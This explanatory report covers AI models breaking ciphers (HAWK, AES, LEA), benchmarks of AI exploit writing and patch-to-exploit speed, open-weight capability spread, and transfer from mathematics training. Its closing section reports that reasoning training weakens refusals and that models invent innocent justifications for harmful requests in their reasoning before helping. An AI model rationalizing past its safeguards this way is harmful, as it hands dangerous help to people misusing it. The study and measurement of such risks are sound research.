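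The attack doesn't put anybody's data at risk. It works only on seven rounds, and it needs the encrypted forms of $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, all encrypted with the same secret key. Encrypting a billion of them every second would take about $10^{15}$ years, or some 90,000 times the age of the universe.

Mythos needed even less expert guidance for AES than for HAWK. At first it made no serious attempt, and wrote that AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind and that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher sent it a few short messages, with no cryptography in them, telling it to aim for something worth publishing. It found the main idea three days after choosing the seven-round target and finished the attack a few days later. The work again cost about $100,000. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) notes, however, that the model worked inside a system the researchers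 had built, and that the researchers decided to study AES and took responsibility for the claims.

### Attacks that anyone can run

Of the two July attacks, the one on HAWK was much easier to check. It comes with a program, so anyone who doubts the mathematics can generate a new key, run the program and see whether it recovers a working key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so checking it means following a long argument about probabilities and operation counts. Mythos took about a week to produce that attack, and two Anthropic researchers, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, spent several hundred hours over nearly a month learning enough cryptography to be confident in it.

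The HAWK attack is the easier of the two to check, and it is much closer to being a weapon for the same reason. If an attack recovers real keys in a reasonable time, researchers can test it by running it, and a thief can use it. If it is too slow to run, experts have to verify it on paper, and it is no use to a thief. In code-breaking, then, the results that are easiest to check tend to be the most dangerous, which is the opposite of what we would expect if checkable answers limited misuse. There are exceptions, since an attack that exists only on paper may contain the idea for a practical one.

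Mythos's attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, also fits this pattern. The best published attack on a 13-round version of LEA (the full version has 24) needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ operations, so nobody could run it. Anthropic reports that Mythos found an attack on the same version that needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages, about a billion, and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. When the researchers announced the attack, they didn't fully understand it, including why some keys were harder to recover than others. But they were much more confident in it than in the AES result, because they could choose a random key and check that the program found it.

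Fluri and colleagues used this easy checking to measure how well models break codes. Their benchmark, CryptanalysisBench, has 191 tasks, each built around one design. The designs, mostly entries from four NIST competitions, include ciphers, signature schemes and hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint. The model receives the source code and normally has two hours to write an attack program. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the requests the rules allow. The finished attack must then work against new secrets. On yes-or-no tasks, it must be right at least 17 times out of 20, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

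People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the designs. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke 32 of these designs, and Claude Mythos 5 broke 42. With sixteen hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine. Some of these results may reflect memorization, because the models' training data could have included the attacks. The researchers checked for this using AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The best attack on AIMer's core appeared in May 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. No model rediscovered that attack's main method. Several recovered the secret with simpler algebra, but they needed at least 25 samples, while the published method could work with 11.

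Only four of the other 142 designs had a published practical attack. The five models broke 14 of the 142 at full strength. Ten of these attacks succeeded because of programming mistakes in the sample code, two because of gaps in the written specifications, and only two because of flaws in the design itself.

One of the two was SpoC, a cipher for small devices. One version of SpoC skips a scrambling step at the start when it encrypts an empty message. With two requests, one of them for an empty message, an attacker can learn enough of the cipher's internal state to work backwards to the full 128-bit key. Two models found this independently. The other was KINDI, a scheme for exchanging keys. Its designers had left out a standard but slow safety step and included a proof that it was unnecessary. Mythos 5 found that the proof relied on a false statement and used the error to recover the secret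 key. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

The main obstacle for the models was turning an idea into working code. In most of the failed attempts on the already broken designs, the model had found the right weakness but ran out of time. Such failures will probably become rarer as models get better at programming. Safeguards seem to stop some of this work. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 both refused the tasks, so the researchers couldn't test them. But refusals do little to restrain someone with a downloaded model, and GLM-5.2 wasn't far behind the closed models on the 49 broken designs.

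### The November lattice result

HAWK was only a candidate, but NIST has already approved other lattice systems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and that the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it. A practical attack on ML-KEM would therefore be very serious.

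On November 30, 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the work of an internal research version of Claude. One of them describes a faster way to attack the family of problems on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely. The attack needs a quantum computer, and its running time is quasi-polynomial. To see what that means, let $n$ measure the size of the problem and compare three ways in which the cost of an attack might grow:

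| Growth of the cost | $n = 1{,}024$ | $n = 2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, $n^3$ | $2^{30}$ | $2^{33}$ |
| Quasi-polynomial, $n^{\log_2 n}$ | $2^{100}$ | $2^{121}$ |
| Exponential, $2^n$ | $2^{1024}$ | $2^{2048}$ |

Cryptographers want problems that scale like the last row, where doubling a problem's size doubles the number of bits of security. In the middle row, doubling the size adds only 21 bits. For a quantum attacker, the new attack moves these lattice problems from roughly the last row to the middle one.

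This is a statement about growth, though, and the standards have a fixed size. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of the systems in use. Older attacks on the same systems need far fewer operations, and even those are impractical.

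A rough calculation shows how the attack can be fast in theory and useless in practice. The cost grows like $n^{c \log_2 n}$ for some constant $c$. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA $n$ is 256, so $\log_2 n$ is 8 and the cost is about

$$256^{8c} = 2^{64c}.$$

An attack that takes more than $2^{1000}$ steps corresponds to a $c$ of more than 15. If $c$ were reduced to 1, the formula would give $2^{64}$ steps. The formula leaves out several factors, so it shows only how sensitive the number of steps is to $c$. The standards also reach higher security levels by combining more blocks of size 256 rather than by increasing $n$, which helps the attack much less than a larger $n$ would.

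Experts disagree somewhat about how worrying this is. Ryan advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now, partly because rushed changes cause mistakes. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also sees no imminent danger, but he regards the underlying problems as no longer hard for quantum computers and points out that constants "can be and very often are improved". The CIRG cryptographers also expect improvements soon. They don't know whether these will ever make the attack practical, and probably no one can know yet.

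The November attack and the HAWK attack both exploit extra algebraic structure in the lattice, which designers add because it makes keys smaller and computation faster. Lattices without this structure are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit. Aaronson had long wondered why NIST didn't simply accept the larger keys.

Even abstract work can have consequences of this kind. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in 2026, was roughly the conjecture that any method for solving a certain kind of logic puzzle needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The conjecture isn't about ciphers, but according to CIRG its refutation has already led to attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. These attacks are only "slightly subexponential", meaning that their running time still grows almost as fast as before. Still, someone screening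 the refutation for dangerous content before publication would have had little reason to stop it.

### Factoring and ciphers in everyday use

RSA is the obvious target in everyday use. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, but the published work is much more modest. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number, which is less than half the length of a typical RSA number today. Claude coordinated the computers but did not invent a new method.

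Six AI-written papers from Google Research may have contributed to the rumours. They concern the Number Field Sieve, the fastest known way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. As Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger explained in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), the papers prove how long this method takes, which people had previously estimated using unproven assumptions. They don't make it faster. Such a proof helps defenders slightly by making their estimates more reliable.

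Google DeepMind came closer to a practical attack. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of that length are left over from older systems. Keys of 2,048 bits or more, the usual choice today, remain secure against both methods.

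Nobody is publicly known to have used AI-discovered mathematics to break a cipher in everyday use. Until December 2026, that was a fairly strong point in favour of the subject version. US agencies then warned that discoveries by AI companies affected some systems in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet".

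In their statement, the companies didn't name the systems or describe the methods. They did say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software, and that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. That suggests older public-key systems such as RSA or its relatives, but this is a guess. The companies also wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. This might be because an attack still costs too much to run, in which case the mathematics itself isn't yet harmful. Or it might be because only a few people know about the attack, in which case the mathematics is already harmful and the public's safety depends on secrecy.

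### What early attacks are worth

The best argument for this research is that cryptography improves when people find attacks. NIST publishes its candidates so that people will try to break them, and human cryptographers have been doing so for decades. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, in about an hour on a laptop. That embarrassed SIKE's supporters, but it was far better than discovering the flaw after banks had adopted the scheme. HAWK's designers are in a similar position, and they helped review the paper that attacked their scheme.

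Failed attacks are useful too. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on unstructured ones. The other three November papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. A failed attack's value as evidence depends on how much effort went into it, so the group has asked AI companies to publish that effort, along with what they attempted and which systems withstood the attacks.

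Some ciphers may also be naturally resistant. Designers of symmetric ciphers such as AES mix data in deliberately messy ways and can add more rounds if they are worried about an attack. Public-key systems need a problem that is easy in one direction but hard to reverse without the key. Mathematicians know only a few such problems, and all have a good deal of structure that an attacker might exploit. The results so far fit this picture. Mythos's work on AES made an attack a few hundred times more efficient, though still impossible to carry out, while its work on HAWK cut the time needed for an attack from centuries to hours.

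This is a good reason to let models do cryptanalysis, but it only defends the people who found these attacks and reported them. It doesn't show that mathematics is harmless, because a criminal or a spy with the same result wouldn't send it to NIST. Human mathematicians have already kept such a result secret. In 2012 researchers discovered that the spyware Flame had used an advanced attack on the hash function MD5 to forge a Microsoft certificate, so that victims' computers accepted the spyware as a genuine update. Cryptographers had been publishing attacks on MD5 for years, but the makers of Flame had worked out their own variant and hadn't published it.

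The better form of the subject version relies on a long gap between theorem and harm, and on the need for equipment that the authorities can see. The gap was long for SIKE, where the attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published 25 years earlier, in 1997. For HAWK, it was much shorter. Van Gent and Pulles published their result in 2025, and in 2026 Mythos needed about 60 hours to turn it into a program that recovers keys. The program also needs no conspicuous equipment, since it starts with a single command and runs on the kind of server that can be rented by the hour.

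## Software attacks as tasks a computer can check

Ten of the fourteen new breaks in CryptanalysisBench came from programming mistakes, which occur in every kind of software. A mistake that lets an outsider misuse a program is called a vulnerability. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of one, for example to read private files or take over a computer. As a training task for a model, writing exploits closely resembles solving mathematics problems with known answers, because a computer can check almost immediately whether an attempt has worked.

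The simplest sign of success is a crash, which a monitoring tool can record without human judgment. To test a full exploit, researchers often hide a random secret where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it, and the attempt succeeds if it returns the secret. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version of this test on the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. They ran each exploit on two copies, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The exploit counted only if it read the secret on the first copy but not on the second.

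A developer can use such a test in place of the answer key in mathematical training without changing the rest of the training loop. At least one company has trained a model on tasks of this kind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 on security tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities.

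### Why skills that are easy to check improve quickly

*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, a July 2025 post by the AI researcher Jason Wei, discusses tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve, such as sudoku puzzles. His "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI eventually to master every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the post, lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: there is an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the reward is graded, so attempts can be ranked.

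Software attacks meet the first three conditions about as well as mathematics does. They may meet the fourth better, because the answer-matching programs used in mathematics often reject right answers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 bugs Anthropic once sent to Firefox's developers were real. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the bugs, and an automatic memory checker had confirmed them.

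Software attacks also suit the fifth condition. In mathematics the usual reward is 1 or 0, but an attempt at an exploit can partly succeed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that divides the path to a full exploit into 16 abilities and uses a program to test for each one. Suppose eight attempts at a hard target all fail, but one gets a step further than the rest. With a reward of 1 or 0, all eight score the same and the model learns nothing. With marks for partial progress, the usual scoring formula gives the best attempt about +2.6, the same as it would give a lone success. ExploitBench is a test, but a developer could easily train a model with the same kind of marking.

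Wei's conditions don't depend on the task's purpose. If he is right, AI will quickly learn any checkable task, whether it is factoring a number, repairing a program or breaking into one. This is nearly the opposite of the idea that checkable answers limit misuse, because AI should master checkable harmful tasks first and improve more slowly at those with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as laboratory work with pathogens.

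Wei's law is a rule of thumb, however, and it is hard to test fairly. Researchers can measure progress precisely only where they have a good check, so they may be missing progress elsewhere. Companies also choose what to train their models on, and they can leave out skills they consider dangerous.

### What Claude Mythos Preview can do

A model can become good at attacking software without being explicitly trained to do it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the HAWK attack, on April 7, 2026. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train it to attack software, yet they found it much better at this than Opus 4.6. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for known flaws in Firefox. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got close 29 more times.

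A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it caused on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6's highest level was 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

The model also worked for people who couldn't have done this themselves. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total, and one of them, costing under $50, found a flaw that had been there for 27 years. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, but an attacker doesn't need to know, because a computer can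 check each result, just as it can check a thief's 300 unreliable guesses at an RSA key.

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead announced access for eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The company offered them up to $100 million in free usage to find flaws in their own programs before attackers had a similar model.

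A company that sells a model has reasons to call it powerful, so outside tests are useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in two ways. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But the simulated network had no staff defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The test shows that the model can take over small, poorly protected networks, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

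Cheng and colleagues report a similar gap on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities that a group of universities built with help from AI companies. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview wrote 157 successful exploits and Opus 4.6 wrote 15. Mythos Preview captured the secret in another 69 cases, which an attacker would also consider successes, but the benchmark didn't count them because the model had used a different flaw from the assigned one.

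The evidence is less clear on finding vulnerabilities than on exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence range of three to 13 months. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more on looking. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

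This split is roughly what one would expect from the available checks. A test can confirm that an exploit works, but progress in discovery is harder to measure because no quick test can show that a model has found every flaw in a program.

### Models that anyone can download

A restricted release helps only until someone publishes a similar model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, because its developer publishes the parameters. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at security tasks, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

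Government evaluators have found gaps of about the same size. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to be "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

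Even if the gap stays steady, dangerous abilities spread, because the best closed models keep improving. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI's later results also suggest that these abilities are spreading. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, whose parameters were released in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks that were more secure than the earlier ones. Glasswing's partners therefore had a head start of roughly half a year.

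### The case for the defenders

Half a year can be enough to fix a lot of software, and the tests that help attackers also help maintainers, the people who look after a program. In Xiao and colleagues' test, the same input is run on the versions of a program from before and after a repair. If it crashes only the old version, that shows the flaw was real and the repair stops that particular attack. Maintainers can also run the same model on new code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it yet.

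There were similar concerns about fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. When fuzzers became widespread, some people feared that they would help attackers. They did, but Carlini and colleagues point out that fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, and expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

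Firefox is the most encouraging example. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Version 148 had fixed 22 found with Opus 4.6. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better techniques for steering models and filtering out their useless reports.

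Mythos Preview also found a bug in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would let attackers forge security certificates. For a customer on a fake banking site, this would be as bad as a break in the cipher's mathematics. But the maintainers could fix the library without replacing the cipher.

### Repairs take longer than attacks

Mozilla has paid staff and a browser that updates itself, but much other software depends on volunteers. Anthropic's May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. Still, a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

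Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and that maintainers had fixed 0.8%. Most of the rest were still waiting for someone to confirm and report them. Probably only a small share of these are false alarms, since about 91% were real when security firms and Anthropic examined 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious.

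Wei's argument helps explain the delay. A computer can check in moments whether an exploit works, but the equivalent check on a repair tests only whether it stops the known attack. Maintainers also have to make sure the repair doesn't break anything else for the program's users. Users then have to install it, and better AI does little to speed that up.

Publishing a repair can temporarily increase the risk of attack, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 published Firefox repairs, and it wrote working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours. The first exploit took less than an hour and was ready 18 days before the repaired browser was due to reach users. Without seeing the source code, the model also wrote exploits from eight of 21 Windows repairs, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

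By October an open-weight model could do this too. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. It succeeded against all six, for about $1,000 each, using only information available when each version came out. The researchers spent more than $100,000 preparing and running the experiments, so a first-time attacker might pay far more than $1,000. They also spent about $100,000 attacking Google's Chrome and failed. Their exploits for the latest Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after they reported it.

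Patches can take a long time to reach people's computers. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Companies that use Microsoft's automatic update service now move faster, but the service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of their computers and doesn't force a restart until day 11. The researchers estimate that, at that pace, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those computers received the patch.

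The balance between attack and defence will probably vary by type of software. A browser with a large security team and automatic weekly updates may well become safer than it was before AI. Medical devices and factory controllers look much more exposed because they may go months without an update, and their owners gain little from being able to confirm a flaw easily if they can't install the fix.

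### Mathematics, code or both

It is unknown how much of this skill comes from mathematical training. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's abilities to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" but don't say how much each contributed. Mathematical training could have improved the model's reasoning.

*Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the model scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 42.3% for Opus 4.6, and 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, up from 80.8%. Both scores rose along with the ability to write exploits, so comparing the two models can't show which kind of training improved that ability. A fairer test would be to train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on code, then give both the tasks in ExploitGym.

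Developers can also train security skills directly, as GLM-5.3 shows. The ability to write exploits probably comes mostly from training on code and security tasks, since it requires detailed knowledge of how programs run. Mathematical training may help a model keep a long chain of reasoning consistent, but that is a guess.

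## What training on mathematics changes outside mathematics

Researchers have tested part of that guess by training models on mathematics and then evaluating them on other tasks. The results are direct evidence about the transfer version of the claim, that skill gained on mathematics does not carry over to other tasks.

Besides changing a model's skills, training on mathematics could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Most general models have learned to refuse them, and later training can weaken that habit even when the new material is harmless. A model that stops refusing becomes more dangerous even if the training taught it nothing useful to an attacker.

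### Gains in science, programming and planning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on three groups of benchmarks. The first covers mathematics. The second covers reasoning in other subjects, such as programming, graduate-level science, planning and medicine. The third covers everyday skills that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

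Their Transferability Index compares a model's improvement outside mathematics with its improvement in mathematics. For a group $g$ of $n_g$ benchmarks, they first average the relative gains,

$$\Delta R_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b\in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{after}}-R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}},$$

where $R_b$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$ before or after the extra training. The index is then

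$$\text{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

An index of 100 means the group's relative improvement equaled that of mathematics, and a negative index means the group got worse.

In a controlled experiment in the same study, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated worked solutions written by a larger model.

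The reinforcement-learning copy's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.0% to 55.7%, a relative gain of 328%. Its gains on the other three mathematics benchmarks were 309%, 45% and 21%, which makes the average across all four 176%. On the four everyday benchmarks, the gains were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 52%. The index is the everyday average as a percentage of the mathematics average, or about 29.

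That looks like a fair amount of transfer, but nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, a set of questions about short passages, on which the score rose from a very low 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that benchmark the index would be about 5. The index can also be enormous for a model that has learned little mathematics, because the gain in mathematics is the divisor. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without long working, got an index of 741.5 for other reasoning. The raw scores, in per cent, are easier to interpret:

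| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

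Both copies gained at least 13 points in science without any science in their training. The planning gains probably overstate how much the copies improved at planning. The questions are multiple choice, and the original model's score of 10.7% is worse than guessing, so it may often have failed to give its answer in the required form. In programming and the everyday skills, one copy improved and the other got worse.

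The models that other people had trained show a similar split. All nine that had learned by imitation got worse at the everyday tasks, while five of the six that had learned by reinforcement learning improved. Some of these models had also trained on other subjects, so the controlled experiment is cleaner evidence. Huan and colleagues conclude that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains. This is less reassuring about misuse than it sounds, because eight of the nine models that had learned by imitation still improved on the group of tasks that includes science, programming and planning. Those skills are much closer to what an attacker needs than answering questions about a story.

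The two methods probably differ because a model in reinforcement learning practises on its own attempts, so its writing changes less. Huan and colleagues asked both copies for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, then compared how each copy and the original model ranked each token. Only 14 tokens had changed rank in the reinforcement-learning copy's response, compared with 158 in the imitator's. Many of those 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a hard proof but not in a resignation email.

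### A habit of working at length

Training on mathematics seems to pass on a way of working more than mathematical knowledge. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of training on mathematics and related material. Some of the models' scores on a graduate-level science test and a logic test are shown below, in per cent. The starting models differ, so scores can be compared only within a row.

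| Training | Science, before and after | Logic, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a large body of mathematical text | 23.2 → 25.3 | 26.3 → 27.3 |
| Imitating answers on mathematics, science and engineering | 30.0 → 28.6 | 37.0 → 33.8 |
| Imitating short mathematical solutions | 30.0 → 27.9 | 37.0 → 34.9 |
| Imitating long mathematical solutions | 50.0 → 55.1 | 65.4 → 73.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 53.0 → 53.0 | 54.8 → 63.9 |

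Both tests offer four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model in the first row did little better. Training a model to imitate short solutions did slight damage, lowering its scores on six of eight tests of general reasoning. Reinforcement learning produced a clear gain in logic but none in science, although a smaller model improved at both.

LIMO, the model that imitated long solutions, trained on only 817 mathematics problems, which can't have taught it much science. But its average response to a logic question grew from about 400 tokens to 2,300, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO and found the same pattern, with an index of 17 for other reasoning and −7 for everyday tasks.

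Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested whether the length of the solutions mattered, using s1.1, a similar model trained on 1,000 problems, most of them mathematical. They had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions much more briefly, then trained the same starting model on the shortened versions. The new model did worse than the starting model on seven of eight tests, whereas the original s1.1 had beaten the starting model by more than 10 points in science.

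This is a problem for the transfer version of the claim. If a general language model learns from training on mathematics to work through problems patiently and check its work, it can apply that habit to the chemistry, biology and computing already covered in its training.

### Skill that spreads through unrelated problems

Transfer can be even harder to contain when one model learns from another. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answer to a problem, and a teacher model scores every token of it. The score is

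$$A_t=\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the token the student wrote and each $p$ is the probability that a model gives it at that point. If the student gave a token a 10% chance and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, and training makes the token more likely. The method never checks whether the final answer is right.

In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) used this method on student models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Students trained only on mathematics problems also improved clearly at programming. With one science-oriented teacher, mathematics problems raised a student's science score about as much as science problems did. Programming or science problems also brought students close to the teacher's level in mathematics. Problems that the teacher had failed in all four attempts worked as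 well as those it always solved.

The students seem to have learned the teacher's general way of reasoning, with the problems serving mostly as practice. One student was better at science than its teacher, and its science score fell after training, whether it trained on mathematics or science. Skills transferred freely between subjects when teacher and student came from the same base model. When they came from different ones, training on mathematics improved programming much less than training on programming did.

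A developer who distils a strong general model can't count on mathematics-only problems to limit what the student model learns. If the teacher model is good at attacking software, the student might learn some of that skill too. Li, Kong and colleagues didn't test this, but their results for programming and science make it plausible.

### Dangerous knowledge in general models

None of these experiments measured a dangerous ability. Programming comes closest, but solving a programming exercise is still far from writing an exploit. The evidence on dangerous abilities comes mostly from tests of finished general models and is much harder to interpret.

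One example is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, soon after a version of the model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, Google reported that Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reaching this threshold triggers more testing and precautions, but it doesn't mean that the model could supply a working weapon.

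A model learns facts about pathogens by reading about them, so Deep Think's weapons-related knowledge should not be attributed to its olympiad training. Deep Think is a general model with broad knowledge and a lot of time to think, both of which help with many subjects. The same problem of attribution arises with Claude Mythos Preview, whose olympiad scores and ability to write exploits rose together.

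A correlation across many models wouldn't settle the question either. Newer models tend to be larger and better trained in every way, on more data, so their scores in mathematics and in dangerous subjects would rise together even if neither affected the other. Isolating the effect of mathematics training takes a controlled experiment like the one by Huan and colleagues, which a company could run on its own dangerous-capability tests at modest cost. The gains in science suggest that the experiment would find some effect, but science exams are a poor guide to its size.

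If a general model has dangerous knowledge, it needs safeguards on release, whether or not that knowledge came from training on mathematics. The source of the knowledge matters more to someone who wants to train a general model further on mathematics and publish the result as a harmless specialist.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Such a specialist might also have lost some of its safeguards in training. A clear example is s1.1, the model that learned from 1,000 mostly mathematical problems. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave its 32-billion-parameter version 1,000 harmful requests and had another model judge the responses. The share judged harmful was 50.3%, up from 9.9% for the model that s1.1 started from. The training problems themselves were harmless, and they also made the model better at science.

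Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, also found that models gave harmful answers far more often after training on mathematics, programming or other reasoning problems. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On 313 requests that a model should plainly refuse, the ordinary models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and their reasoning counterparts did so 60% to 95% of the time. The standard was strict, since a response counted as harmful if it contained even one non-trivial useful detail, but it can't alone explain such a large increase because it applied both before and after the training.

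The models could still recognize harmful requests, correctly classifying 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked directly whether each one was safe. Harmful answers often began in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model would note that a request was harmful, supply an innocent explanation that the user had never given, and then help. This kind of reasoning accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

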